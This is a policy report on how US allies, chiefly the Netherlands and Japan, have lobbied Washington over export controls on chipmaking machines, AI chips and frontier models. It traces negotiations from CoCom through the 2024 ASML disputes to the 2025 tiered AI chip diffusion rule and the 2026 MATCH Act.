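# Allied lobbying of Washington as a way to influence frontier AI

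## How an ally's request to Washington could affect frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building them. Few US allies host a company that builds such models, but many sell machines or parts that the builders depend on, and most buy chips or model access from American firms. American rules on that trade therefore matter a great deal to them. Allied lobbying is any attempt by an ally's government, parliament or companies to change American policy, in private or in public. The Netherlands is now lobbying over the MATCH Act, a bill that would make allies match American controls on chipmaking machines or let Washington impose them. Its parliament and prime minister both approached the US Congress about the bill in the first days of December 2026.

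### Chips, and who makes them

Developers train a model by running an enormous number of calculations on many thousands of specialised processors, called AI chips, at once. OpenAI trained GPT-4, its leading model of 2023, on around 25,000 Nvidia chips for 90 to 100 days, according to leaked data described in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* An expert interviewed for the article thought a training run of 10^27 calculations would need at least 200,000 chips.

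AI developers' chip fleets have grown. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 103,000 Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2023 and 1.7 million two years later. American companies own all five developers in that dataset. Most of the computing power used for research goes not to the training runs that produce named models but to experiments at various scales, synthetic data, and models that the company never releases (Denain and Wu, *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, 2026). A laboratory with enough chips for one big run could therefore still lack enough for the research that comes before it.

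*Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) calls the United States and China "producer states" and all other countries, to varying degrees, "dependent states". Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, used a sample of 164 frontier models released in 2025. Chinese organisations released 79 of them, American organisations 68, and the rest of the world 17.

The supply chain for chips looks quite different. Its key companies sit in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, as *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out. (That paper counts all five as allies. Taiwan has no defence treaty with the United States, but it belongs in the group for this purpose.) Akimitsu's figures, as of July 2026, show how few suppliers there are at each step:

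- A single firm supplies about 86% of AI accelerators, the processors themselves.
- Factories in Taiwan make 92% of leading-edge logic chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC does about 90% of the advanced packaging that joins processor and memory.
- SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make all of the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside the processor.
- ASML of the Netherlands is the only maker of extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits.
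- Five firms hold 70% of the market for wafer-fabrication equipment. Japan's place in the chain is largely here, with companies such as Tokyo Electron.

Akimitsu adds that a supplier in such a position has power because it can withhold its product, as governments do with export controls, rather than because it can raise the price. If an input makes up a share θ of a product's cost, a 1% rise in the input's price raises the product's cost by θ%. The metal gallium accounts for a negligible part of a chip's cost, so even a large rise in its price has little effect, but a chip factory that cannot get any gallium is in real trouble. The argument is weaker for lithography machines, which are a serious expense for any factory, but the conclusion still holds.

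### How American law reaches a foreign machine

An export control is a legal requirement to get a government licence before selling certain goods or technology abroad. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces most of the controls that matter for AI. Whether a seller needs a licence depends on the item, the destination, the buyer and the intended use. BIS can grant the licence, refuse it or attach conditions.

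Besides American exports, these controls cover certain goods that foreign companies make abroad with American technology, software or tools. BIS claims jurisdiction over those goods under the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which is in practice a family of rules. Each rule applies to a sale only if both the product and the destination or buyer fall within its scope.

A company in Asia might design and build an advanced etching machine with its own engineers and sell it to a chip factory in China. The machine contains a small controller chip made with American equipment. Under the version of the rule adopted in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), that one chip brings the machine within the product scope, and the seller's knowledge that the machine is going to China satisfies the destination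 scope. Unless an exemption applies, the company needs an American licence for the sale, even though neither party is American and nothing crosses an American border.

Avoiding American chips is unlikely to free a seller from US export controls. BIS concluded from supply-chain data that American tools are so common in chip plants that sellers should presume any integrated circuit was made with at least one. A chip in the machine is therefore a warning sign that the seller has to resolve before shipping.

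This version exempts sellers in countries on a BIS list from the licence requirement, provided they have no parent company in China or another country of concern. BIS said it listed these countries because their governments belong to multilateral export control regimes and have the authority to control the key machines themselves. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* describes the exemptions as a reward for countries such as Japan and the Netherlands that aligned their own controls with American policy.

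In June 2026 the Commerce Department extended export controls beyond hardware. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), on 12 June the department sent Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person anywhere could access its Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched the models off for everybody. The diffusion rule of January 2025, a tiered rule on AI chip exports that Washington had since abandoned, had covered model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. In the June letter, however, the department claimed the power to license the models themselves, and even remote use of them. Mayer Brown's lawyers called both claims novel, since the department's Bureau of Industry and Security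 had advised three times between 2009 and 2014 that remote access to software was not an export.

### From a request to a laboratory

An ally's request to Washington affects frontier AI only if it changes American policy, the policy change affects somebody's access to chips, chipmaking machines or models, and the change in access alters the course of AI development.

Any of these steps can fail. Congress or BIS may ignore the request, or may do what the ally wants for reasons of its own. A new rule may not change access, for instance because BIS was already granting the licences that the old rule required, or because the manufacturer has no chips to spare. Any extra chips may go to a bank or a weather service instead of being used to train a frontier model. The middle steps can happen quickly when nothing blocks them, as the June letter shows. Woodward and Rogoyski note that companies and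 public bodies in allied states were cut off without notice, and that their contracts gave them no way to seek redress.

The effect also depends on whose access is at stake. A government that asks for more AI chips wants them for its own data centres. The Dutch government is instead defending ASML's sales to China, which brought in €27 billion over three years, between 26% and 36% of the company's revenue, according to NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026). If the Dutch succeed, the first AI developers affected will probably be Chinese. An ally can also affect AI without aiming to. Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, the Dutch trade minister, told reporters that the bill touched "the core of our economy and our earning capacity". Any effect on AI would be a by-product of that concern, which matters for the later question of whether influence through an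 ally counts as agency.

### Channels, and what the public can see of them

The most direct channel is consultation between governments. In June 2026, Dutch minister Sjoerdsma went to Washington to discuss the MATCH Act with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, according to Dutch IT Channel's *Minister Sjoerdsma spreekt in Washington over exportrestricties ASML*. It was the second such trip by Dutch ministers in a short period. Consultation suits rules that BIS writes, because the officials in these meetings can change them. It is less suited to bills, because the Commerce Secretary has no vote in Congress.

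Public statements put the ally's position on record and commit its government to that position at home. Sjoerdsma told the Dutch parliament on 26 November that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*). He was speaking in Dutch to MPs, which suggests that Congress was only part of his intended audience.

A week later the parliament itself wrote to Congress, after a broad majority passed a motion calling for the letter. Parliaments rarely address each other so directly, according to Nieuws.nl's *Tweede Kamer vraagt VS exportbeperkingen ASML te stoppen* (2026). Prime Minister Rob Jetten then announced his own direct appeal, as reported in The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML* (2026).

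Governments and companies can also send written comments on a proposed or new rule, but for chip controls this chance can come after the rule is already in force. BIS issued its main chip rules of 2022 and 2023 as "interim final" rules, which it could enforce before the comment period ended. It did this to prevent buyers from stockpiling, according to *Export Controls* (2024), a report by GAO, the investigative office of Congress. Likewise, the rule on foreign machines took effect on 2 December 2024, and comments were due by 31 January 2025.

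Companies also lobby, usually through American subsidiaries or hired firms, and this work can require disclosure under the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA), which Congress passed in 1938 to control Nazi propaganda. Anyone in the United States who agrees to represent a "foreign principal" in covered activities must register with the Justice Department within ten days, report periodically, and file copies of public communications within 48 hours of distributing them, according to Kelley Drye's *Overview of the U.S. Foreign Agents Registration Act*. Foreign principals include companies as well as governments; Covington's *The Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA)* (2023) gives the foreign parent of an American subsidiary as an example. Wilful violations carry up to five years in prison.

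Most corporate lobbyists never file under FARA, because an exemption lets them register instead under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, which is less onerous and carries less stigma. According to Inside Political Law's *New Department of Justice FARA Opinion May Narrow the LDA Exemption* (2019), agents cannot use the exemption if they work for a foreign government or political party, or if one is the "principal beneficiary" of their work, whoever the client is. So a Washington firm that lobbies for the Dutch government should register under FARA, while one that lobbies for a Dutch manufacturer will normally file under the 1995 act. It is harder to tell which law applies when a company fights a bill that its government also regards as a threat to the national economy.

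The lighter filings give little detail. Tokyo Electron U.S. Holdings' *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the second quarter lists contacts between the Japanese equipment maker's American subsidiary and both houses of Congress, the Commerce Department and the National Security Council. The topics included export controls, tariffs and research funding, and the subsidiary declared that its Japanese parent had a "general interest" in all of them. It did not disclose what it wanted done about export controls, and was not required to. Ministers and diplomats who speak for their own governments do not have to register at all, so there are no filings for the consultations most likely to matter.

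### Telling influence from luck

If Washington does what an ally wanted, that is only weak evidence that the ally influenced the decision. Because so much lobbying happens out of sight, people may still infer influence this way, and four questions help to check the inference.

1. What exactly did the ally ask for, and when?
2. What changed afterwards, in the text of the rule or in its timing?
3. Who else wanted the same change?
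4. What would probably have happened if the ally had kept quiet?

An allied protest against the controls on Anthropic's models could have looked effective even if it made no difference. Suppose an allied government had protested on 13 June. On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain "trusted partners" from the licence requirement for one of the models, and he later withdrew the controls altogether. But Anthropic itself wanted its products back on the market, and a customer with employees in Canada had gone to court to have the order struck down. The first organisations to regain access were American ones that run or defend critical infrastructure, which would be surprising if allied complaints were driving the decision. Lutnick lifted the controls after Anthropic had added safeguards, according to Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models*. On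 this evidence, the controls would probably have been lifted without any protest from abroad.

The exemption for machines shipped from listed countries is harder to interpret. The text changed in a way that favours particular allies, which is better evidence of allied influence than a general relaxation that everybody wanted. But if CSIS is right that the exemption was a reward, the Netherlands and Japan got it by adopting controls that Washington had asked for, so at least some of the influence ran from Washington to the allies. Crediting the allies with more influence would require some sign that they bargained for the exemption and that BIS would otherwise have left it out.

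It is also hard to tell when an ally has failed. A bill may pass over an ally's objections and still be milder than its first draft because of them. Officials may also soften a rule in advance because they expect a complaint, in which case there is no request to find. The most convincing evidence of influence would be a specific detail that appears after the ally asked for it and that nobody else had much reason to want.

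## Negotiations over chipmaking machines, 1949 to 2024

The United States and its allies have bargained over each other's exports since 1949, when they set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) to keep strategic goods from the Soviet Union and other Communist countries. The Netherlands was one of the seven countries that began work in January 1950, and Japan joined in 1953. CoCom was not based on a treaty, and its members probably never put their agreement in writing, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979), a study for Congress.

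### What consensus gave CoCom's smaller members

Members kept common lists of military, nuclear and industrial goods, and each country applied them through its own licensing system. If a company wanted to sell a listed item, its government had to ask for an exception, and every other member had to agree. Changes to the lists also needed unanimity, according to a paper in the CIA's archive.

A small member could therefore keep a new item off the lists, which protected its exporters. But once an item was on a list, any member could stop any other from selling it, and the United States used this power far more than anyone else. In 1977 CoCom considered 1,087 requests for exceptions and refused 31. The United States objected to 30 of those 31. It submitted 419 of the requests itself, and CoCom refused none of them.

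The allies did get a shorter embargo list, which fell from 285 items in January 1952 to 118 in July 1958. The Office of Technology Assessment attributes changes like this partly to European pressure and partly to shifts in relations with Moscow. An ally could also override a CoCom refusal by declaring the sale to be in its national interest, but members did this only about a dozen times in thirty years.

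Western Europe received almost $6.3 billion in American aid in 1949, more than three times the value of its entire trade with Eastern Europe. The Battle Act allowed Washington to cut off aid to countries that shipped embargoed goods. Washington never did so, and the Office could not tell whether the threat had worked or whether American officials had wanted to avoid a quarrel. By 1955 that trade was worth more than the aid, but the United States still had influence over the group. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, it persuaded its partners to adopt a policy of no exceptions, according to the National Academies.

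CoCom could not punish anyone who broke its rules. Between 1982 and 1984 Toshiba Machine, a Japanese subsidiary of Toshiba, sold the Soviet Union eight machine tools that could shape submarine propellers. Kongsberg, a Norwegian arms manufacturer, supplied the electronic controllers. The Japanese companies involved got the export permit by falsely describing the machines. An informant told the American government about the sale at the end of 1986, and the Pentagon concluded that the sale had helped make Soviet submarines quieter and so harder to track.

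A Tokyo court fined Toshiba Machine 2 million yen and gave two executives suspended prison sentences. The reaction in the United States did the company far more harm. Washington imposed sanctions on Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg, and members of Congress smashed Toshiba radios with hammers for the cameras. The chairman and president of the parent company, Toshiba, resigned, although its subsidiary had made the sale, and Japan's trade minister travelled to Washington to apologise. Between 1987 and 1989 Toshiba paid for a lobbying campaign in Congress that was reputedly the largest until then. Its lawyers argued, with some success, that Toshiba and Toshiba Machine were separate companies.

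In January 1988 the United States and 15 allies agreed to spend more time and money on policing exports and to remove some items from the lists of controlled products, as Lachica and Browning (1988) reported in *West Tightens Technology-Export Rules But Shortens List of Controlled Products*. The plan came from the United States, but European members had wanted shorter lists for decades. Similar bargains came up in the chip negotiations, with allies doing more of the enforcement and Washington making some concessions on how it was done.

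CoCom closed in 1994, and the Wassenaar Arrangement replaced it two years later. Its members still set a common control list by consensus, but each decides alone whether to grant a licence. The United States thus lost its veto over Dutch and Japanese exports. To stop a sale, it now had to persuade the other government or bring the product under American law.

### The Dutch licence that lapsed in 2019

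At first Washington had to rely on persuasion. The Dutch government had licensed ASML to ship an extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machine to a customer in China. American defence officials met their Dutch counterparts at the Dutch embassy in Washington in late 2018 and in January 2019, according to *Why ASML is the EU's most Important Bargaining Chip*, from the Institute for European Policymaking at Bocconi University. Reuters' *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale* reported that Secretary of State Mike Pompeo lobbied the Dutch government and that White House officials showed Prime Minister Mark Rutte a classified intelligence report.

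The licence expired on 30 June 2019, and the government did not issue a new one in the eight weeks when it would normally have considered a renewal. Rutte received the intelligence report only in July, according to eeNews Europe's *US lobbied hard to deny China EUV lithography*. In the Bocconi account, he had agreed before the expiry date not to renew. If so, the report reinforced a decision he had already made.

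Washington had no formal means of stopping the sale of the machine, as van Gerven pointed out in *ASML forced to put Chinese EUV order on hold after US pressure*. A foreign product with American parts normally comes under US export controls only if those parts make up more than 25% of its value, and eeNews Europe notes that ASML's machines fell below that share. The administration was considering a lower threshold. The licence was Dutch, although Fortune's *US widens chip controls, leans on Netherlands to stop fixing chipmaking machines* (2024) later attributed the block to American rules.

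In this first step, the Netherlands moved toward the US position on a machine it had previously been willing to license. It quietly let a permit expire, which avoided a public ban and left the government free to change its mind. According to the Bocconi account, American officials doubted that the Dutch would hold out forever and sought more control of their own.

### Washington goes first, October 2022

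On 7 October 2022 the Biden administration restricted American sales to China of advanced AI chips and of the equipment for making advanced chips. It had consulted allies but acted alone. It also used the Foreign Direct Product Rule to stop foreign companies from selling certain chips to China. It did not apply the rule to chipmaking machines (Swanson, 2023, *Netherlands and Japan Said to Join U.S. in Curbing Chip Technology*), so ASML and its Japanese counterparts could keep selling theirs.

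CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal* gives two reasons why the administration acted before its allies. Chinese factories were buying equipment as fast as they could in anticipation of controls, so delay would have let them buy more. The administration also wanted to show allies that it would not ask them to bear costs it was unwilling to bear itself.

This was risky because Dutch and Japanese companies might develop replacements for the machines that American companies could no longer sell to China. CSIS thought China would probably need decades to replace this equipment on its own, but perhaps only a year or two with Dutch or Japanese help. American toolmakers would then have lost a large market and gained stronger competitors, while China still got the equipment. The two allies mattered even more in lithography, where their companies had over 99%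 of the world market for the main machines in 2019.

For the next few months the Netherlands and Japan were probably in their strongest bargaining position of the whole period. Washington had already restricted its own companies, but the policy would fail in the long run unless the Dutch and Japanese governments joined it, and Washington had no rule in place that could compel them to.

### The understanding of January 2023

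Dutch and Japanese officials went to Washington in late January 2023 for talks led by President Biden's national security adviser, according to Fortune (2023). On 27 January they agreed to bar some shipments of their most advanced chipmaking machines to China. None of the governments announced the agreement, so Swanson learned of it from people familiar with it. Some officials told CSIS that "understanding" was a better word than "deal" because details remained open.

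CSIS concluded that the allies had committed not to let their companies fill the gap that American toolmakers had left in China, and to restrict exports of advanced lithography machines. During the talks, the Dutch and Japanese had worried that foreign competitors would replace them if they left the Chinese market. A joint arrangement partly addressed this worry because it also restrained the competitors most able to replace them. It suited American companies for the same reason.

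The allies moved toward the American position on substance, and Washington made concessions on how the agreement was presented, such as keeping it secret. China had used trade restrictions as punishment before, and the participants seem to have hoped that secrecy would make retaliation less likely. CSIS thought that the White House would have loved a public signing ceremony, and that it had secured the agreement partly by respecting the allies' wish for discretion.

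The other accommodation, if CSIS is right, was in the wording of the American rule. The Netherlands could not easily add machines to the Wassenaar list, because the consensus requirement that had protected it from the United States in CoCom now gave Russia a veto, which Russia had made clear it would use. EU-wide controls needed unanimity as well. But European law allows a single member state to require licences for unlisted goods that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction, and the Dutch cabinet could use this power without a vote in parliament. The October 2022 rule explained at length how advanced chips helped China's nuclear and missile programmes. CSIS believed this was true, but also that Washington repeated it so often partly to remind the Dutch government of this power.

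### The Dutch draw a line, March to October 2023

Negotiators next argued over which machines to control besides EUV, focusing on DUV immersion lithography machines, which print chip circuits with deep ultraviolet light and are made mainly by ASML. These are less precise than EUV machines, but a factory can partly compensate by printing one layer in several passes, which is called multipatterning. SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, used multipatterning to make 7-nanometre chips, including AI chips for the Chinese company Huawei, according to CSIS. Limiting DUV immersion machines would therefore affect how many AI chips China could make.

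On 8 March 2023 the Dutch government told parliament that it would expand its export controls. Its letter, quoted in WorldECR's *Dutch confirm additional semiconductor export controls* (2023), set three goals for licensing decisions: preventing Dutch goods from contributing to undesirable uses such as weapons, avoiding long-term strategic dependencies, and keeping the country's technological lead. The third goal was a Dutch interest, not an American one. The government had already described this framework to parliament on 1 December 2022, after the American rule but before the January talks.

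Trade minister Liesje Schreinemacher also said that any further restrictions should be multilateral, according to Export Compliance Daily (2023). Japan's trade minister was more cautious, saying a day after the Dutch letter that Tokyo had not yet decided, LexBlog reported. Japan did adopt new controls of its own later that year.

The Dutch rule came out on 30 June and took effect on 1 September. It required a Dutch licence, decided case by case, for ASML's NXT:2000i and later immersion machines and left the company's older machines uncontrolled, according to ASML's *Statement regarding Dutch government's export control regulations announcement* (2023). ASML expected no material effect on its finances. Schreinemacher said the government had acted on national security grounds, according to Silicon Semiconductor's *Dutch Government publishes additional semiconductor export measures*.

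The rule was narrower than CSIS had expected. CSIS had inferred from American priorities and Dutch law that the January understanding covered all immersion machines. The rule instead covered the machines that ASML had predicted in March. At that point the government had spoken only of the "most advanced" machines, and ASML said it had received no exact definition. In its *Statement regarding additional export controls* (2023), the company took the phrase to mean the NXT:2000i and later, a category it had defined itself for investors.

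The match might mean that ASML shaped the rule. The company had said in January that it would keep talking to the authorities while they worked out the details (ASML, 2023). But it may just have been well informed, or the governments may have agreed on that limit from the start. In any case, the Netherlands restricted fewer machines than at least some well-placed observers thought Washington wanted.

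About seven weeks after the Dutch rule came into force, the United States acted alone to extend controls to some of the older machines that the rule had left out. On 17 October 2023 BIS abolished the 25% threshold for certain advanced lithography machines, so any American content could now bring one under US law. The change affected mid-range immersion machines, though only for a limited number of advanced factories. According to Rhodium Group's *Slaying Self-Reliance*, the purpose was to force the Netherlands to accept wider controls on DUV machines.

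### Shipments and repairs, 2024

The Dutch government still allowed deliveries of even the machines it controlled for a time. ASML held licences to ship three of its best DUV machines to Chinese firms until January 2024. Weeks before that deadline, American officials asked ASML to stop some of the shipments immediately, and it cancelled them, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Pushed Netherlands to Stop ASML China-Bound Chip Machines* (2024).

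The Dutch government had apparently been reluctant to make the request itself. The Star's *US pushes chipmaker to block sales to China* (2024) reported that Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, had called the government late in 2023, and that Dutch officials had asked the Americans to contact ASML directly. But on 1 January 2024 ASML announced that the government had partially revoked a licence for two models, the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i, affecting a small number of Chinese customers. ASML's *Statement regarding partial revocation export license* (2024) gives no reason for the decision. The Netherlands had again moved toward Washington's position, this time by withdrawing permission it had already given.

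The dispute then turned to machines already in China. Lithography equipment needs constant maintenance and spare parts, so a ban on servicing could reduce the output of a factory that had bought its machines legally. Fortune reported that by April 2024 the Biden administration was urging the Netherlands to stop companies from servicing sensitive equipment they had sold before the Dutch controls took effect. In June, Alan Estevez, the American official in charge of export controls, visited the Netherlands and Japan to ask for a wider version of the 2023 agreement, according to Silicon UK's *US To Exempt Allies From Expanded China Chip Equipment Export Rules*.

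In July 2024, Washington added a threat to its request, telling the Dutch and Japanese governments that it was considering using the Foreign Direct Product Rule to limit servicing and repair, according to a Bloomberg report reposted by Air Freight News. Yet by the end of the month, officials were planning to exempt toolmakers in both countries from a new version of the rule, and ASML's shares rose 6.5% in a morning. The sources for Bloomberg Law's *ASML, Tokyo Electron Dodge New US Chip Export Rules, For Now* (2024) warned that the plan could still change.

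On 6 September the Dutch government began requiring its own licences for the 1970i and 1980i, the two older machines that Washington had brought under American control the year before. The Star's *Dutch government retakes export control over two ASML tools from US* (2024) described this as a practical step that should ease tension between the two governments. Trade minister Reinette Klever said she was doing it "for our safety", because technological developments had made exports of these machines riskier.

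In this compromise, the Netherlands accepted controls on machines it had not controlled in 2023, and the United States gave back the decisions on individual sales. ASML would now apply to The Hague for export licences. This change matters little unless the two governments would decide an application differently.

In October 2024 US lawmakers also warned Japan's ambassador in Washington about sales of chipmaking equipment to China. Tokyo therefore had to consider what Congress might do as well as what it could negotiate with the administration.

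### Did the December 2024 exemption follow from allied objections?

The new rule appeared on 2 December 2024 and covered foreign machines containing even one chip made with American tools. The Bureau of Industry and Security put the Netherlands and Japan on its list of 33 exempt countries. It also exempted companies in any other country with equivalent controls, meaning that the country listed the same items and reviewed applications under the same policy.

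The exemption depends on where a machine is shipped from. A Japanese company that exports from Japan avoids the new requirement, but it may need an American licence to ship the same machine from a factory in Malaysia. This limit had some value for the allied governments. ASML had threatened early in 2024 to move operations out of the Netherlands, and CSIS points out that the rule gave the company less reason to leave, because American controls would apply to it abroad.

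The exemption clearly benefited Dutch and Japanese toolmakers, and their American competitors had little reason to want it, which is evidence of allied influence. The timing also fits, since Washington threatened the two allies with a rule in July and published a version in December that mostly exempted them.

But other explanations for the exemption fit at least as well. BIS cited the listed governments' own legal powers and their membership of export control regimes, not their objections. The Financial Times, as cited in IO+'s *US-China chip war* (2024), reported that the Netherlands would be exempt because it already had its own restrictions. Rhodium Group thought that Japan and the Netherlands were probably about to tighten their controls again, and that without this coordination Washington could easily have dropped the exemption.

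In July, Reuters' sources named South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands among the countries to be exempt, according to RTÉ's *New US rule on foreign chip equipment exports to China*, but South Korea was not on the December list. It too belongs to the Wassenaar Arrangement, so membership of an export control regime cannot explain why it was left out. But it had not adopted controls equivalent to the American ones, and officials told CSIS that the exemption was an incentive for it to join the arrangement the United States had with the Netherlands and Japan.

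Germany complicates this explanation because it was on the list even though it makes important components for chip machines and had so far resisted aligning its controls with Washington's. Rhodium Group expected that the United States might remove it later if it kept resisting. The list also included countries such as Iceland and Latvia, for which the exemption was largely symbolic. BIS seems to have used the list both as a general courtesy to friendly governments and to put pressure on the few whose companies mattered.

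The United States exempted the Netherlands and Japan after months of disagreement with them about servicing. The evidence does not establish that their objections led to the exemption. Washington more likely granted it because both countries had already adopted much of what it wanted and it expected more from them. Their resistance may have affected what Washington asked for in return, but there is no good public evidence of this.

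### Concessions, or an American policy in allied hands

On one reading of these years, the allies used their position well. They gained time, restricted exports of fewer machines than Washington wanted, and kept the power to license their own companies' exports. On another reading, they carried out an American policy and negotiated only its details.

The delay evidently gave Chinese factories time to buy a much more advanced mix of lithography machines. According to Rhodium Group, the average price of the systems China imported rose by more than 200% between early 2022 and early 2024, while the global average price of ASML's non-EUV systems rose by about 20%. The trend peaked in the second half of 2023, between the January understanding and the full application of the Dutch rules. Some of the machines went to cities where Huawei and its partners were developing advanced chips.

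The allies may not have won this delay by bargaining. Swanson reported at the outset that both countries would need time to change their laws and regulations, and Dutch ministers may have needed most of 2023 to do so. The decision to let ASML deliver until January 2024 looks more deliberate, and Washington cut that part of the delay short.

The Dutch rule of June 2023 did not cover the 1970i and 1980i, but the United States controlled them by that autumn, and the Netherlands did so a year later. The allies held out longer on servicing, which Washington had made a priority. Servicing is the best example of an American demand that the Netherlands did not meet. According to Bits&Chips' *US pushes Netherlands, others to tighten export curbs*, the Dutch government still allowed ASML to service machines in China after the Trump administration took office, when an American official was again threatening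 unilateral action.

Control over licences is harder to value. A government that issues its own licences can decide cases slowly, read the rules narrowly and permit sales that Washington would refuse. The Netherlands used that freedom when it licensed deliveries in late 2023, but then gave some of it up under pressure.

Neither reading allows for the possibility that the Dutch government agreed with the policy. Prime Minister Dick Schoof said in January 2025 that the Biden administration had "pushed very hard" and that the two countries "are aligned" on China, in an interview reported in Bloomberg Government's *Trump to Push Hard on ASML Export Controls, Dutch Premier Says* (2025). Both statements can be true. Ministers consistently cited Dutch security, and they had access to intelligence that the public lacks. But they would say the same if they were giving in to pressure, and the sequence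 of events makes full agreement hard to believe. The government had licensed an EUV sale before the Americans objected. In June 2023 it chose not to control two machines, and it controlled them only after Washington had done so.

The second reading therefore better describes the direction of policy. Nearly every step took the Netherlands closer to the American position, and Japan broadly did the same, although its part in the talks is much less visible. The first reading is right about the terms, some of which were worth having. The allies mostly obtained relief from American demands. These negotiations show little sign that either government persuaded Washington to abandon its aim of denying China advanced chipmaking, or tried to.

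The allies' bargaining position also changed as American law reached further. In 2019 Washington could not stop an EUV sale without Dutch consent, and its late-2022 controls on machines would eventually have failed without allied help. By December 2024 BIS claimed jurisdiction over almost any advanced chipmaking machine in the world, but it still wanted the allies' cooperation. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said that month that China must not be able to buy the same equipment from Japan, Korea or Europe, and "that's why we have to work with them". American officials also told CSIS that the new limits on equipment for multipatterning would work best if allies adopted them. The Netherlands and Japan were exempt from the American rules, but BIS could now end that by taking them off the list of exempt countries.

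## The tiered rule on AI chip exports and what allies objected to, January 2025

In January 2025 the United States moved to limit how many AI chips most countries, including many of its allies, could buy. Earlier negotiations had been about what the Netherlands and Japan could sell to China. The new limits applied to allies' own data centres, so countries without a large chip industry, such as Poland, now had a direct interest in American export controls. Unlike the Netherlands, these countries had little they could withhold as leverage.

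The Biden administration issued the diffusion rule on 13 January, a week before it left office. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) required an American licence to ship the most advanced AI chips to any country, but exempted some buyers and capped sales to others. The rule was partly meant to stop diversion, as the bureau said Chinese companies had bought chips through subsidiaries in countries without controls. The bureau also wanted developers to build the largest chip clusters, which can train frontier models, only where the risk of theft was low.

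American leadership was also an open aim. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo told reporters it was critical for the United States to stay ahead in AI, according to DW's *US places fresh export restrictions on AI chips* (2025). The White House promised in *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that trusted companies could expand abroad "while keeping frontier training at home".

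### Three groups of countries

The first tier had 18 places besides the United States: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. Companies based in these places could buy any quantity of chips for use there without a licence. The third tier included Macau and the countries under American arms embargoes, such as China, Russia and Iran. BIS would normally refuse licences for them, as it already did. Every other country was in the second tier and faced a cap.

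Sales to the first tier came with some conditions, although the White House said that "no restrictions" applied to them. Before the first shipment, a buyer had to sign a certificate promising not to pass the chips to any company headquartered or located outside the tier without American permission. It also had to promise not to rent them to such a company for training the most advanced closed models. The exemption covered only companies both located and headquartered in the tier, so a Polish company's data centre in Germany did not qualify.

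These promises made first-tier companies partly responsible for restricting everybody else. A German firm would have needed Washington's permission to send surplus chips to a customer in Warsaw, although Germany and Poland are both in the EU's single market.

For the first tier, BIS said it had chosen countries whose governments had measures to prevent diversion and whose companies were likely to use advanced AI in ways that served shared interests. It did not explain how it had rated individual countries. All four foreign economies with key positions in the chip supply chain were in the first tier, but so were Ireland and New Zealand. The tier also differed from the list BIS had drawn up six weeks earlier, in December, for chipmaking machines. It included South Korea, which was not on the December list, and left out Latvia, which was.

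### The caps in numbers

BIS set its limits in total processing performance, which Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025) defines as twice the number of multiply-and-add operations a chip performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation. The rule covered chips rated at 4,800 or more, as well as some lower-rated chips with high performance for their size.

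The familiar chip counts come from the White House. They work out to about 15,800 points per chip, roughly the rating of Nvidia's H100. Buyers of newer, faster chips would have reached the same limits with fewer of them.

| Limit | Total processing performance | Approximate number of chips |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| Second-tier country, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
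| The same country with a government agreement | up to 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
| Nationally certified company, per country, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
| The same company in 2027 | 5.06 billion | 320,000 |

The national cap was a total for all three years. Polskie Radio's *U.S. AI chip export curbs place Poland in ‘second tier’* (2025) described it as an annual limit, which would have made it three times as large. BIS intended to approve licences until a country reached its cap and refuse them afterwards. Chips exported before 2025 did not count towards the cap.

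Small orders needed no licence and did not count towards the cap either. The White House expected the overwhelming majority of orders, especially those from universities and hospitals, to qualify. The Polish Institute of International Affairs asked in *U.S. Imposes Export Restrictions on Advanced Integrated Circuits* (2025) whether buyers could get around the cap by setting up sham companies to place many small orders. BIS had partly addressed this by applying the limit to the ultimate parent company, so a group could not multiply its allowance through subsidiaries. Shell companies with no visible common owner would have been harder to catch.

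A second-tier government could double its country's cap by reaching an agreement with Washington. According to the White House, the agreement required the government to align its export controls, clean energy and technology security efforts with those of the United States.

### Certified buyers and their security conditions

BIS reserved the largest quantities for companies it had vetted and certified. Universal certification was open only to companies based in the United States or the first tier, and let them build data centres anywhere outside the third tier under a single authorisation. National certification was also open to second-tier companies but covered one country at a time. Chips bought under either certification did not count towards the national cap (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, 2025).

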